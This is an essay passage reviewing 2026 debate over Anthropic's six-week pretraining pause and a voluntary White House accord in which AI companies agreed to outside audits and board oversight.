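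Many of the people most worried about AI thought this was far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model in which the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. He points out that even if each of six more generations of Claude brought a 14-day wait, the total would be 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

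Sceptics can object that even six weeks is too long to hold back a useful product over a danger they consider imaginary. In September, Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's warnings lead people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and trying to shape regulation in its own favour. The announcement also came 11 days after the company's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). One reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished training a model and was presenting a normal gap between projects as a sacrifice.

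Another reader there defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, arguing that if the chance of a good outcome is 80% when Anthropic builds the most powerful systems and 60% when a rival does, dropping out makes everyone less safe. Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. The two positions differ partly over whether others would follow. If a general halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, stopping alone would improve the odds only if it had more than about a 57% chance of causing that halt. The reader's percentages also assume that Anthropic really is safer than its rivals, which its own staff are badly placed to judge.

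Lifland's figure of two or three days is how much later dangerous AI would arrive. By that measure the delay achieves almost nothing, but the figure doesn't account for what Anthropic does with the time. Better security protects the company's option to stop, because it could no longer hold the model back if thieves copied the weights. Outsiders could judge the decision far better if Anthropic published the standard it wanted to meet and then showed that the model met it before training began.

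### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

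Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the audits and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments of this kind, so stricter rules could bring it business, but the question is still fair, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can usually find a lenient one.

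The opposite complaint, that rules for a speculative danger will slow real progress, is a weak objection to promises that companies can drop. The objection would be stronger if the accord became law, which the White House is considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei wants to go further and let the government block the release and internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

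If existential risk is imaginary, the companies will have spent some fees and staff time on the accord, and the auditors may still find ordinary security flaws. If the risk is real, the accord's value depends on whether anyone acts on what the auditors find. An audit has no value as information if the company would release the model regardless of the findings. The clearest sign that these audits matter would be a company postponing a profitable release because its auditor objected.
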